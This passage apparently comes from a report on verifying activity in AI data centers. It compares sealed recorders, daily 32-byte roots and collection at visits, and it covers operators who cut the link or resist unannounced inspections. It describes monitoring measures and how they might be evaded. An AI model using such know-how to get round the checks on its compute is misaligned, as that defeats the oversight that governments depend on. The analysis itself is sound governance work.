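| Sealed recorder | By its arrival on day 30, if the recorder's clock and seals held | None between visits, then one 32-byte root | The recorder logs the silence, but the verifier learns of it only at the next visit |
| One root a day | By day 31, on the verifier's own clock | About 17 bits in 90 days through faults, if the limit is three | The verifier notices within a day, and earlier dates remain valid |
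| Collection at visits | By day 90 | None between visits, then one 32-byte root | There is no link to cut, and the operator can refuse the visit |

If the operator stopped sending roots on day 40, the records up to day 39 would keep their dates, but later ones might be datable only to day 90. Other governments could demand an explanation on day 41, but the operator could always blame the equipment, so they would have to decide beforehand how long the link could stay down.

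The recorder and the daily root also work well together, because the recorder dates traffic to within minutes and the roots would stop anyone who broke into it from rewriting the days already covered. This combination seems the best available arrangement if the operator will allow 32 bytes a day. Otherwise, a recorder is still much better than collection at visits alone, provided that its seals hold.

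All three arrangements assume that nothing can bypass the taps. Cankaya's overview calls for continuous monitoring of the cables, the perimeter, and everyone who enters, along with the equipment they touch. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* adds enclosures, sensors, radio jamming, and unannounced hardware inspections, and estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the cluster's price. A military could probably afford the parts, but a commander who objects to releasing 32 bytes a day would probably also object to foreign inspectors arriving unannounced and asking to open the servers.
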